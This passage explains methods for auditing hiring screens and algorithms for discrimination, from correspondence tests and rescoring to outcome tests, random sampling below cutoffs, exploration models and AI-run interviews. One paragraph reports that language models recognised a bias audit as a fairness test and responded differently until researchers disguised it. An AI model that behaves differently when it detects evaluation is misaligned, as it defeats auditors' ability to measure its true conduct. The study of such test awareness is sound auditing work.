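Experiments of this kind, called correspondence tests, first studied human employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, each randomly given a name that sounded White or African American. Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks. Because the names were assigned at random, the two groups of résumés were equally good on average, so the names must have caused the gap. A better résumé also raised callbacks more for White names than for African-American ones.

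For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters ran the largest test of this kind, sending 83,643 applications for 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

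Some employers required a personality test or other assessment. The researchers filled in answers that would pass, so their experiment could not detect bias in those assessments. They also found that the racial gap varied little among the outside companies that run employers' hiring websites, and inferred that screening algorithms probably do not explain why some employers discriminate more than others. A bias common to all the websites would not show up in that comparison.

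Software makes these tests much easier because an auditor can rescore the same application, changing one detail each time. In the running example, suppose the deduction depends entirely on a sign of group membership that the auditor can remove. Both versions of an application contain the same noise, so removing the sign raises every group B score by exactly 0.5. Of every 1,000 applicants in group B, 97 then move above the cutoff.

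The auditor can name those 97 people but cannot tell which of them are the 36 who are skilled in the example. The cutoff removes another 44 skilled people from group B whose scores would stay below 1.0 even without the deduction, and rescoring does not find them.

In Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model's answer was yes only for the White name in 953 of 24,024 such pairs, and only for the Black name in 443. The difference, 510 pairs, is the 2.12-point gap. Yet the decision differed in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%, so a small average gap can hide many more changed decisions. The model's gap is almost identical to the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues report as their main result, although Gao and colleagues describe it as larger than the 1.6 points they quote for human employers.

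### Checking the test itself

A language model may recognise that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four identical applications under different names, the models tied them every time. When the researchers later asked what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not show that they were hiding a racial preference. To get a usable result, the researchers mixed the names with applications of varying quality, and only 2% of the models' answers then identified a fairness test.

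Vohra and Ravikiran also planted known disparities in the medical triage rankings to test whether their method would find them. It measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Auditors who find no bias should therefore also report the smallest bias they could have detected.

Even a simple name swap can mislead if the Black and White names are paired with different applications. In one part of the study, this made Black names appear to score 0.32 points lower. The gap shrank to 0.01 points when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

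Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, automated the whole procedure at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Language models wrote 100 base résumés and versions of them that each added one signal, such as age or disability. The researchers then ranked the résumés for five jobs and calculated nine fairness measures. Changes in score and in who reached the shortlist stayed within tolerance, but measures of movement in the ranking and of ranking quality gave borderline warnings. One of these warnings was for the neutral résumés, which had no added signal. Yashwant and colleagues conclude that auditors should use several measures. The false alarm is also a reason to try each measure on neutral résumés first.

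Outsiders can often study only the scoring software's results. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues collected search rankings of about 26,000 candidates and inferred their gender mostly from first names. Minority groups were under-represented near the top of many searches. LinkedIn's score also reflects how likely a candidate is to reply to a recruiter, so the gap may not come from LinkedIn's estimate of who is qualified.

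### Rescoring every decision

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) proposes rescoring every application that a screen has judged. The method sets protected attributes, such as sex and race, to the values of the advantaged group, scores the application again and flags it if the decision changes. It also estimates how many points each attribute added to or removed from the score.

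Despite the title, Barach tested simple models rather than hiring software. Barach trained these "applicant tracking systems" on two public datasets. One was Adult, a set of US census records in which an income above $50,000 stood in for advancing to the next stage. The other was COMPAS, which contains records on criminal defendants. The models received the protected attributes directly, which a commercial hiring tool would normally avoid.

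The model advanced 12.8% of the people in 14,653 census records, and the impact ratio for women was 0.078. Altering the attributes changed 8.0% of decisions. Barach calls a decision harmed if the model rejected someone but advanced them after the alteration, and 0.9% of all decisions were harmed.

Barach then ranked decisions by how much the score changed. This ranking identified the changed decisions with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for flagging people by group. Reviewing the top 5% of the ranking found 55% of the harmed people. These results are less impressive than they look, because rescoring also defines which decisions count as changed. An auditor who has rescored everyone already knows which rejections became acceptances, and could find all the harmed people by reviewing 0.9% of decisions.

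The other 7.1% of decisions changed from acceptance to rejection. Reversing every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449, but by these figures it would also cut the share of people advanced from 12.8% to about 6.6%. Most of the reversals would be new rejections, which is hard to reconcile with the method as described, because giving everyone the advantaged group's attributes should rarely lower a score.

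The explanations are also incomplete. In Barach's worked example, an applicant's score rises from 28.1 to 66.3 after the alteration, but the listed attributes account for only 21.5 of the 38 points.

Barach attributes the remaining gap between men and women to education and working hours, which correlate with the protected attributes. Whether education and working hours make the score unfair depends on whether they reflect ability equally well in each group, which rescoring cannot show.

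### Testing fairness methods on audit data

Researchers can also use correspondence tests to check methods for making hiring models fairer. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an earlier test of age discrimination, which sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Callback rates were 18% lower for applicants aged about 50, and 35% lower for those aged about 65, than for applicants aged about 30. Because the résumés were comparable by design, callback rates would have been equal without discrimination. Researchers cannot assume this when they use ordinary hiring records, because the groups may differ in skill.

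The researchers trained models to predict callbacks, as an employer might if it automated its past decisions. They then tried a common remedy, equalizing the two age groups' callback rates in the training data by deleting older applicants who had received no callback.

To judge the result, the researchers compared false positive rates, meaning the share of applicants the model selected among those who, according to the test data, should not have received a callback. When the test data used the employers' actual decisions, the remedy seemed to overcorrect. One type of model, a random forest, had a false positive rate 3.1 percentage points higher for older applicants.

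Those decisions were biased, so the researchers also built a corrected set. They estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chance of a callback, then reversed the decisions that age seemed most likely to have determined until callback rates were equal across age groups. Measured against the corrected decisions, the random forest favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points and a neural network favoured them by 9.5. Correcting the training data in the same way reduced the random forest's gap to 1.7 points.

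The researchers next removed some résumés to make the data more like real applicant records, so that 90% of younger applicants spoke Spanish and only 10% of older ones did. Employers preferred Spanish speakers. The neural network now appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points when measured against the original decisions, and younger ones by 27 points against the corrected decisions.

The corrected decisions are still estimates, since nobody knows which older applicants lost a callback because of their age. Using the same procedure to correct both the training and the test data also gives the researchers' method an advantage. The models predicted callbacks only slightly better than chance, with AUCs below 0.6, and Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true measure of applicants' quality. The study more firmly supports Fawkes and colleagues' point that a model can pass a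 fairness test because the test data share its bias.

### What changing a signal leaves untouched

A correspondence test measures the causal effect of the signal the auditor changed, but other signals can still bias the score. If an auditor changes a woman's name but leaves her women's college on the résumé, any penalty for the college will apply to both versions, so comparing their scores won't reveal it. Changing more details can expose more of these proxies but may also change the applicant's qualifications. Replacing a career break with a job, for example, adds experience, so a higher score would not prove that the original score was biased.

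Some screens score data that contain nothing for an auditor to change. The record from a pymetrics game contains an applicant's choices and reaction times but no name, and an auditor cannot work out how the same person would have played as a member of another group.

Rescoring also misses unequal noise. In the earlier example where group B's scores were only noisier, changing an applicant's name would not affect the score. The audit would find no bias, although 63% of skilled applicants in group B pass, compared with 72% in group A.

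The test also does not show whether the listed qualifications measure skill equally well for all applicants. For example, a résumé parser that overlooks military job titles lowers the scores of both versions of a veteran's application by the same amount, so the difference between them is zero.

Kline and colleagues warn that audits may miss bias against people whose qualifications lie outside the range tested. If every invented applicant would score 2.0 before the half-point deduction, all of them pass a cutoff of 1.0 whichever group they seem to belong to. An auditor would then need to see the scores, not just the decisions, to detect the deduction.

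### Do hires from one group perform better?

An outcome test uses job performance instead of invented applications. The economist Gary Becker proposed the idea, and *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) explains it with bank loans. If Black borrowers repay more often than White borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally creditworthy Black applicants. Similarly, if an employer's hires from one group perform better than its other hires, the employer may have held applicants from that group to a higher standard.

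This reasoning gives the right answer in the running example. If the employer hires everyone who passes and measures their skill accurately, the hires from group B have an average skill of 1.35, compared with 1.09 for those from group A. Group B did face a higher bar, because its members had to make up for the deduction.

In the variant with equal pass rates, where group B's scores have both a deduction and extra noise, the averages are 0.76 for group B and 1.09 for group A. An outcome test would suggest that the screen favours group B, although only 52% of group B's skilled applicants pass, compared with 72% of group A's.

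The outcome test is partly right here. An applicant who scores exactly 1.0 has an expected skill of 0.44 in group B and 0.64 in group A, so the employer is accepting weaker candidates from group B. The test detects the weak applicants whom noise lifted over the cutoff, but it has no data on the strong applicants whom noise pushed below it.

### Averages and the people at the margin

The test can also mislead when the employer knows each applicant's exact chance of success. Suppose the employer hires anyone whose chance is at least 60%. In group A, 100 applicants have a 65% chance and 100 have a 95% chance. In group B, 100 have a 65% chance and 100 have a 75% chance. The employer hires everyone, and 80% of group A's hires succeed but only 70% of group B's. The bar seems lower for group B, although it is the same for both groups.

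Now suppose the employer raises the bar to 70% for group B only. It rejects the 100 people with a 65% chance and hires the others, 75% of whom succeed. That is still below group A's 80%, so the test still suggests that the employer favours group B, even though the employer is rejecting people in group B whom it would have hired if they were in group A.

Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The bar determines how good the weakest hires are, but the average also depends on how far the other hires are above it. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) makes the same point about hiring, where an auditor sees outcomes only for people who got the job. The right comparison here is between the weakest hires from each group, who after the change have a 65% chance in group A and a 75% chance in group B.

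When humans make the decisions, people near the bar are hard to identify because nobody records how close each case was. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, used 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina to estimate both the bar and how risk was distributed in each group. They found that infra-marginality can make the ordinary outcome test misleading in practice. But Gaebler and Goel object that such estimates depend on the exact form of the model, which the data alone cannot confirm.

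Gaebler and Goel instead combine the outcome test with a comparison of selection rates. If a group is selected less often and its selected members do better, they conclude that the group faced a higher bar. They prove this conclusion correct when a group's share of applicants steadily rises, or steadily falls, as the estimated chance of success rises. In the running example, group B has a lower pass rate and higher average skill, so the combined test detects the bias. In World 2, group B has a lower pass rate but also lower average skill, at 0.85, so the test is inconclusive.

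The condition is most plausible when decision-makers can judge both groups equally accurately, so it is doubtful when a score is noisier for one group. Gaebler and Goel found that it roughly held in data on lending, law schools, criminal defendants and police stops, but they did not test hiring data. In the example with only extra noise, group A has the lower pass rate and the higher average. The combined test would therefore indicate that group A faced the higher bar, even though skilled members of group B are more likely to fail.

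### What an automated score adds

An automated score makes it easier to find people near the cutoff, because the employer can look up everyone who scored just above 1.0. In the running example, their average skill is 0.96 in group B and 0.64 in group A. With a ranking, the employer can similarly compare candidates ranked next to each other. But *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) notes that a small bias may go undetected, because even an unbiased ranking puts slightly better candidates first.

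With enough hires, the employer can also fit a line for each group that predicts skill from the score. A deduction from a group's scores raises its line, so group B's line is 0.32 higher throughout in the running example. Extra noise in a group's scores flattens its line. In the variant with equal pass rates, each additional point of score predicts 0.64 more skill in group A but only 0.31 more in group B. The flatter slope shows that the score is less informative about skill in group B, which the employer could not learn from pass rates or rescoring.

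The lines still do not show directly whether equally skilled people have equal chances. In World 2, equally skilled people do have equal chances, but group B's line is 0.18 lower than group A's because the same noisy score implies less skill in a group with lower average skill.

These comparisons all depend on fair performance ratings. If supervisors share the score's bias, the outcome test wrongly suggests that the screen favours group B. The performance measure also has to capture what the employer wants. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) shows that an outcome test's validity depends on how closely decisions are tied to the outcomes the auditor compares. An employer that also values how long people stay may appear biased if the auditor measures only output.

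Good interviews can also hide the score's bias from a comparison of hires. Suppose that after the running example's cutoff, a perfect interview selects only people with a skill of at least 2. The hires' average skill is then 2.38 in group A and 2.40 in group B, a difference that no realistic study would detect. Yet the cutoff has removed 14% of the people with a skill of at least 2 in group B and only 4% in group A.

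### Validation studies and range restriction

Employers usually check a score with a validation study, which correlates it with job performance. If they have data only on people who passed, the correlation is too low because those people's scores vary less than the scores of all applicants. This is called range restriction.

In the running example, the correlation between score and skill is 0.80 among all applicants in each group. Among those who pass, it falls to 0.53 in group A and 0.49 in group B. The score seems less accurate for group B only because the cutoff leaves a narrower range of that group's scores.

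The standard correction multiplies out the lost variation:

corrected correlation = *rU* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*U*²)

Here *r* is the correlation among those who passed, and *U* is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores of those who passed. In group A, these standard deviations are 1.25 and 0.59, so *U* is about 2.1. With *r* at 0.53, the formula gives 0.80, the correct figure. It also gives 0.80 for group B.

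The formula assumes that the employer selected people only on this score, that skill rises with the score along a straight line, and that skill varies equally around the line at every score. The last two assumptions have to hold below the cutoff, where the employer has no performance data. If the employer also selected people by interview, it would need a different correction. Even a perfect correction does not reveal the half-point deduction, because the deduction does not change the correlation within group B.

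Psychologists have disagreed since 2022 about when to apply such corrections. In many validation studies, existing employees take a new test. Their employer did not use that test to hire them, so their scores may vary almost as much as applicants' scores. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier reviews had corrected too much. They concluded that selection methods remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. Their work suggests that structured interviews may predict performance better than cognitive ability tests, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* from SIOP, a professional society for workplace psychologists.

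In simulations by Sackett and colleagues, existing employees' scores tended to vary at least 90% as much as applicants' scores. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* disputes this, citing evidence that range restriction among existing employees can be larger. *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* maintains that restriction in studies of existing employees is often negligible, and that reviewers should not apply figures from studies of new hires to those studies.

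The choice of estimate can matter a good deal. If a study finds a correlation of 0.25, the formula corrects it to 0.28 when employees' scores vary 90% as much as applicants' scores, and to 0.36 when they vary two thirds as much. Sackett and colleagues' caution seems right when nobody knows how the employees were originally chosen. But an employer that scores all its applicants can calculate the variation directly instead of borrowing an estimate.

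### Audit types compared

| Audit | Data needed | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rates | Each applicant's group and result | Unequal pass rates | Unequal chances for skilled people; whether the groups differ in skill |
| Outside study of rankings | Search results and inferred groups | Under-representation near the top | Why it occurs; people the search left out |
| Correspondence test of employers | Invented applications and replies | The average effect of a signal on callbacks | Unaltered signals; bias at later stages |
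| Rescoring | Applications and access to the software | The effect of a signal on each score | Unaltered proxies; unequal noise; qualifications that measure skill unequally |
| Outcome test | Fair performance ratings of hires | Some cases of a higher bar | Differences at the margin; skilled people who failed |
| Prediction lines by group | Scores and fair ratings of many hires | Deductions and unequal noise, if the groups are equally skilled | Errors that occur only below the cutoff; bias shared with ratings |
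| Validation study | Scores and ratings of hires or employees | Whether the score predicts performance | A fixed deduction from one group's scores |

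## Letting applicants below the threshold through

None of these audits measures the skill of the applicants who failed the screen. An employer can learn how skilled they are only by assessing some of them, and the simplest way to choose which ones is at random.

### Advancing a random sample

Suppose the employer in the running example receives 4,000 applications from each group in a year. It interviews everyone who scores 1.0 or more. Its software also picks one in ten of the people below the cutoff at random and sends them to the same interview, which for now measures skill perfectly. Each person in the sample stands for ten people below the cutoff, so:

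estimated skilled people removed = skilled people found in the sample ÷ fraction advanced

If the score is biased, as in World 1, typical results would be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People below the cutoff | 3,152 | 3,540 |
| Advanced at random | 315 | 354 |
| Skilled people found in the sample | 18 | 32 |
| Estimated skilled people removed | 180 | 320 |
| Margin of error | ±81 | ±106 |
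| Skilled people who passed the cutoff | 460 | 316 |
| Estimated true positive rate | 72% | 50% |
| Range for the true positive rate | 64% to 82% | 43% to 60% |

If a share *p* of *n* sampled people are skilled, the margin of error on that share is 1.96 × √[*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]. In group B, 32 of the 354 people sampled were skilled, or 9.0%, with a margin of error of 3.0 percentage points. Among 3,540 people below the cutoff, that margin is about 106 people.

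The two ranges for the true positive rate do not overlap, so the employer has good evidence that its screen treats skilled people in group B worse. Without the sample, the bounds on group B's rate were 9.4% and 100%, under a slightly looser definition of skill. In World 2, where the score is fair, the sample would contain only about eight skilled people from group B, and the group's estimated true positive rate would be 70%, close to group A's 72%.

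A small employer will struggle to get a useful estimate. If it samples only 40 people from group B, it should expect to find three or four skilled ones, and the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, as large as the share it is trying to measure. It could combine data from several years or vacancies, but pooling can hide a problem in one job, as it did at pymetrics.

The estimate also depends on the interview. If interviewers share the score's bias, they will underrate the sampled members of group B too. They should at least not know who came from the sample, because an interviewer who knows a candidate failed the screen may expect a poor performance. And if half of the people invited decline the interview, the employer again has to guess how skilled that half are.

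### What the sample costs

In the example, the employer holds 669 extra interviews and finds 50 skilled people, or about one in 13. More than half of those who passed the cutoff are skilled. Most people in the sample prepare for an interview and then fail it.

The employer can waste fewer interviews by sampling more heavily just below the cutoff. Of group B's 3,540 rejected applicants, 388 score between 0.5 and 1.0, and 144 of those are skilled. The other 3,152 include 176 skilled people. If the employer interviews one in two of the applicants just below the cutoff and one in 20 of the rest, it does 352 interviews, almost the same number as before, but finds about 81 skilled people instead of 32. To estimate how many skilled people it rejected from group B, the employer counts each skilled person it finds just below the cutoff as two people and each one it finds among the rest as 20. The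 estimate is still about 320 on average, and its margin of error rises only from about 106 to 116.

Whether the exercise is worth its cost depends on what the employer can do with the result. Suppose a skilled interviewee is worth 1 unit and an interview costs 0.27 units, the cost at which 1.0 is the right cutoff for group A. In group B, the simple sample loses about 64 units and the targeted one about 14. Removing the half-point deduction would gain about 39 units a year, so the simple sample would pay for itself in under two years and the targeted one in under five months. In World 2, the employer would spend the money and find no deduction to remove.

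Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, notes that people sometimes regard deliberate randomisation by algorithms as taboo or unethical. Applicants chosen by lottery carry a burden so that the employer can learn, but they also get a chance at the job, which the cutoff would have denied them. An employer could also tell applicants about the lottery in advance. The objection would be stronger if the employer randomly rejected people who had passed, which this design does not require.

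### Lenient and strict screeners

An employer whose recruiters read the applications may already have something close to an experiment. Suppose it assigns applications to recruiters at random, and two recruiters get 1,000 each. The strict one interviews 40 people, and four get the job. The lenient one interviews 60, and seven get the job. Because the two piles are alike on average, the 20 extra interviews produce three extra hires, a rate of 15%. Only 10% of the people the strict recruiter interviews get the job, so the people whom only the lenient recruiter would interview are more promising.

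This calculation assumes that the lenient recruiter would also have interviewed everyone the strict one chose, and that the recruiter affects an applicant's chances only by deciding whether to interview them. It gives no information about applicants whom every recruiter rejects.

Li and colleagues used this method at the Fortune 500 company they studied, which assigned applicants to résumé screeners at random. After allowing for the type, level and location of the job, a screener at the 75th percentile of leniency had a pass rate 50% higher than one at the 25th. Yet the applicants whom stricter screeners passed were no more likely to get the job after an interview. The stricter screeners apparently rejected more people without improving the quality of those who remained.

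Software with a fixed cutoff requires the same score from every applicant. But if an employer interviews the top 50 applicants for every vacancy, the effective cutoff changes with the number of applicants. Someone who scores 0.8 may get an interview in a quiet month and miss one in a busy month. The employer could use quiet months to learn about applicants who usually miss the cutoff, provided that applicants with the same score are equally skilled in quiet and busy months.

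### Hiring as exploration

Random advancement treats all rejected applicants alike, although the employer knows much more about some kinds than others. Li and colleagues designed a rule that favours the applicants whose prospects are most uncertain. They treat hiring as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose between slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler can exploit, by playing the machine with the best record so far, or explore, by trying another to learn its odds. A gambler who never explores may stay with an inferior machine forever.

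Their rule computes an upper confidence bound, an optimistic estimate of each applicant's chance of getting the job if interviewed:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × exploration bonus

The bonus is larger for applicants whose characteristics are far from the average, especially if those characteristics vary little among past interviewees. With a single characteristic, the bonus is the applicant's distance from the average divided by the square root of the sum of past interviewees' squared distances from that average.

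For example, suppose 100 of 2,500 past interviewees studied theatre. The model gives theatre graduates a 10% chance of getting the job and everyone else 20%. The bonus adds 0.19 to a theatre graduate's score and less than 0.01 to anyone else's, so theatre graduates score 0.29 and the others 0.21, and the employer interviews the theatre graduates. After 400 more of these interviews, the bonus adds 0.08. If 10% of the theatre graduates have got the job, their score falls to 0.18 and the employer goes back to the others. If 25% have, their score is 0.33 and the employer keeps interviewing them. With a standard model, the employer would have stopped at the 10% prediction and learned nothing more about theatre graduates.

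The researchers trained both kinds of model on people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, and then simulated each model's choices among 39,947 applications from January 2018 to April 2019. Each model selected as many people for interviews as the company had, and updated its predictions after every 100 applicants.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Women's share of interviews | Interviews that lead to a hire |
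|---|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploration model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The standard model more than tripled the share of interviews that led to a hire, but it more than halved the share of interviews that went to Black and Hispanic applicants. The exploration model's hire rate was about five percentage points lower than the standard model's, but it interviewed nearly six times as many Black and Hispanic applicants. It was not programmed to increase diversity, but it gave these applicants slightly larger bonuses on average because they, or their other characteristics, were less common in the data.

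### How the study handled missing outcomes

The company never interviewed many of the people the models chose, so their outcomes are missing. Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways, each with a different weakness.

The first comparison used only people the company had interviewed. The researchers trained another model to imitate the recruiters' choices and compared its rankings with the standard model's. When the two models disagreed about interviewees, 17% to 20% of those the standard model ranked higher got the job, against 5% to 8% of those the imitation model ranked higher. The researchers didn't have to guess any missing outcomes. However, recruiters may have been good at spotting hopeless applicants, and the comparison doesn't measure that skill because those applicants were never interviewed.

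The second produced the yields in the table by giving extra weight to interviewees who resembled applicants the company seldom interviewed. This method requires that every applicant the models chose had some estimated chance of selection by a recruiter, and all of them did. Strict screeners chose no better than lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters were not using valuable hidden information.

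The third used the lenient screeners to study borderline applicants. Those with high scores from either model were more likely to get the job than those with low scores. Borderline applicants with high exploration scores were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while those with high standard scores were less likely to be. This evidence depends least on assumptions about hidden information, but it covers only people whom a lenient recruiter would have interviewed.

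The three methods agree, so the result is hard to dismiss as a product of one assumption, but it still comes from a simulation of one company's past. A model could learn only from people whom both it and the real recruiters had selected. If it selected 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed five of them, it received five results. The researchers saw no clear sign of either model learning during the 16 months, so they created a sharper test in which the quality of Black applicants rose until every one of them would get the job. The exploration model detected this much sooner than the standard model, which selected few Black applicants for interviews and so had few results to learn from.

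A larger limitation is that the models predict who gets hired, and the managers who make that decision may share the recruiters' bias. Of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, only 296 had a performance rating. Among them, high exploration scores went with better ratings in some comparisons, and applicants whom recruiters would have favoured did no better than others, or slightly worse. There is thus no sign that recruiters were accepting fewer hires in exchange for better performers, but data on 296 people who passed every stage of selection cannot establish that the models find better workers.

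An exploration rule doesn't give a simple estimate of how many skilled people a cutoff removes. It selects the applicants with the highest scores, so most applicants are either certain to be selected or certain not to be, and the employer can't divide the number of skilled people it finds by a known sampling fraction. An employer that wants such an estimate should also keep a small random sample of applicants below the cutoff.

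### Interviewing people whom recruiters had rejected

Cowgill ran an experiment on real hiring decisions at a large company recruiting software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on several years of applications to predict who would receive an offer, then used it to score about 40,000 new applicants. Roughly 800 had a predicted chance of at least 10%. The company guaranteed interviews to a random half of these applicants, while human screeners judged the other half as usual. Interviewers did not know about the experiment.

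In the second half, about 50% got an interview. The guarantee raised this by 30 percentage points, to about 80%, and most of the rest had withdrawn. Each half had 400 people, so the guarantee led to about 120 extra interviews with applicants who passed the algorithm but whom the screeners would have rejected, usually for a lack of qualifications. Cowgill divided the extra offers by the extra interviews and found that 37% of these applicants got an offer, a higher rate than among candidates who passed both the algorithm and the screeners. About 87% accepted their offers, and those who joined were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, on measures that included the amount of code they wrote.

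The gains came from applicants without the usual credentials, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and people with no referral or previous experience. This is surprising, because the algorithm counted everyone without an offer as a failure, including people nobody had interviewed. Rambachan and Roth warn that labeling applicants this way passes on the recruiters' bias.

Cowgill attributes this to the screeners' inconsistency. If recruiters always reject graduates of an unfamiliar college, the training data records those graduates only as failures, and the algorithm learns to reject them too. If recruiters sometimes let one through for arbitrary reasons, these exceptions act as an accidental experiment from which the algorithm can learn that such graduates do well. In Cowgill's model, the algorithm can increase the bias when recruiters are only slightly inconsistent, because it copies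 their bias and removes the exceptions. With enough inconsistency, the algorithm reduces the bias, though it eliminates it only if recruiters had been choosing at random.

The experiment shows that a screen can reject people who turn out to be better than those it accepts, and that an employer can find this out by conducting about 120 interviews. But it tested only the human screen, because none of the other 39,000 or so applicants, who fell below the algorithm's cutoff, received a guaranteed interview. An employer that wanted to test its software would have to run the lottery among applicants below that cutoff instead.

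### Giving everyone the interview

Employers use early cutoffs because interviews are expensive. Software that conducts interviews could make the cutoff unnecessary, and two recent sets of field experiments suggest that such interviews produce useful information.

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied a 30- to 40-minute interview in which a language model asks about each skill the job requires, follows up on the answers and rates the candidate. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with micro1, which sells the interview. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the interview. The researchers then randomly assigned each applicant to recruiters who saw only the résumé and a résumé score, or to recruiters who also saw the interview report. The recruiters chose 140 finalists, of whom 108 turned up for an interview with a hiring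 manager, who did not know which recruiters had chosen them. If absentees are counted as failures, 46% of the finalists chosen with the report passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it.

The standard error of that 17.5-point difference is 8.5 points, so the true effect could be small or very large. Recruiters with the report chose people whose résumé scores were 5.55 points lower on average, but who were far more likely to have shown adequate skill in the interview. In historical data, the report improved predictions of final-interview success most for junior candidates, whose résumés contain the least information about them. The people who rose in the rankings when the interview replaced the résumé score had 2.7 years of experience on average, against 5.6 for those who fell, so screening on résumés would have hidden some capable beginners.

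The second experiment used the interview in ordinary hiring for a junior engineering job with 34,493 applicants. The company invited 25,536 of them to take it, and only a quarter did. The pass rate for finalists from this group was again higher than for finalists chosen from résumés, this time by 20 percentage points, but with 35 finalists in each set, chance could explain the unadjusted gap.

Dropouts are a serious problem for recovering hidden skill this way. Aka and colleagues found that, after controlling for résumés and background, predicted interview performance did little to explain who dropped out. If dropping out had nothing to do with skill, the requirement would lose three quarters of the skilled people in every group, whereas the biased cutoff in the running example loses half of those in group B. Some dropouts were probably not looking hard for a job. Five months later, 16% of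 dropouts reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 22% of finishers. But an employer that counts only finishers cannot tell whether a dropout lacked interest or time.

Dropping out may also differ between groups. In this experiment, women were 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found a much larger difference in a related format, where applicants record answers without an interviewer. Requiring this format cut the share of applicants who continued by more than half, including among the most qualified, and the drop was largest among women.

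Most people who take the automated interview still face a cutoff. The company in the second experiment gave a "pass" label to candidates who had at least two years' experience and reached set levels in three technical skills, in soft skills and in a score for honest test-taking. Of about 6,400 candidates who finished the interview, 287 earned the label. Recruiters could choose anyone, but they concentrated on those 287. The interview provides better evidence than a résumé, but its rating is another proxy score with its own threshold, and the experience requirement is a traditional filter. An independent developer reviewed 60 interviews and agreed with 96.1% of the software's judgements about whether candidates had shown any proficiency in a skill. That supports the ratings overall, but the sample is too small to show whether they are equally accurate for each group.

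Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026) reports a larger trial, which randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview by a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. According to Chicago Booth's account of the research, some applicants could choose between the two. Human recruiters made all the decisions, based on the interview and a standardised test. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive. The AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more relevant information, which should reduce noise in the evidence recruiters see.

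This is better evidence than a final interview can provide, because it follows people into the job. Zhao and Wei point out that the trial covers one recruitment provider and mostly entry-level service work, and that some applicants refused the AI interview or had technical failures. The trial also kept the early cutoff, since only applicants who had passed an initial screening entered it, according to its registration (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025, *Voice AI and Job Interviews*). It therefore shows that software can collect the evidence cheaply, but not what the software would find among applicants rejected at the first screen.

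### Reserving a place on the shortlist

An employer can also set a rule about who must be interviewed. The best-known example is the Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League adopted in 2002. It required teams to interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out when such a rule replaces a weaker finalist with a stronger one, though critics worry that it does the reverse.

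In the model, a committee picks two finalists from *n* applicants in a majority group and *αn* in a minority group. Potential follows the same power law in both groups, with a few people far better than the rest. The chance that someone's potential exceeds *t* is *t* raised to the power −(1 + *δ*). If *δ* is 1, a quarter of applicants exceed 2 and one in a hundred exceeds 10. The committee sees majority applicants' potential correctly but divides minority applicants' potential by *β*.

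The rule makes a difference only when the committee would have chosen two majority finalists. It then replaces the second of them with the highest-ranked minority applicant. For large *n*, the average potential of the person added, divided by that of the person removed, has an exact formula. When *δ* is 1 it simplifies to:

ratio = 2√*α* × (1 + *c*)^1.5 × [1 − √(*c* ÷ (1 + *c*)) × (1 + 1 ÷ (2 + 2*c*))], where *c* = *α* ÷ *β*²

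The rule raises the quality of the shortlist on average if the ratio is above 1.

If the groups are equal in size (*α* = 1) and the committee halves its estimate of minority applicants' potential (*β* = 2), then *c* is 0.25 and the ratio is 1.05. Without the rule, this committee would choose two majority finalists in 64% of searches. In those searches, the rule would replace one finalist with someone about 5% better on average. If *β* is only 1.5, the ratio is 0.88 and the rule lowers quality. The rule breaks even at a *β* of about 1.85, which is a severe bias.

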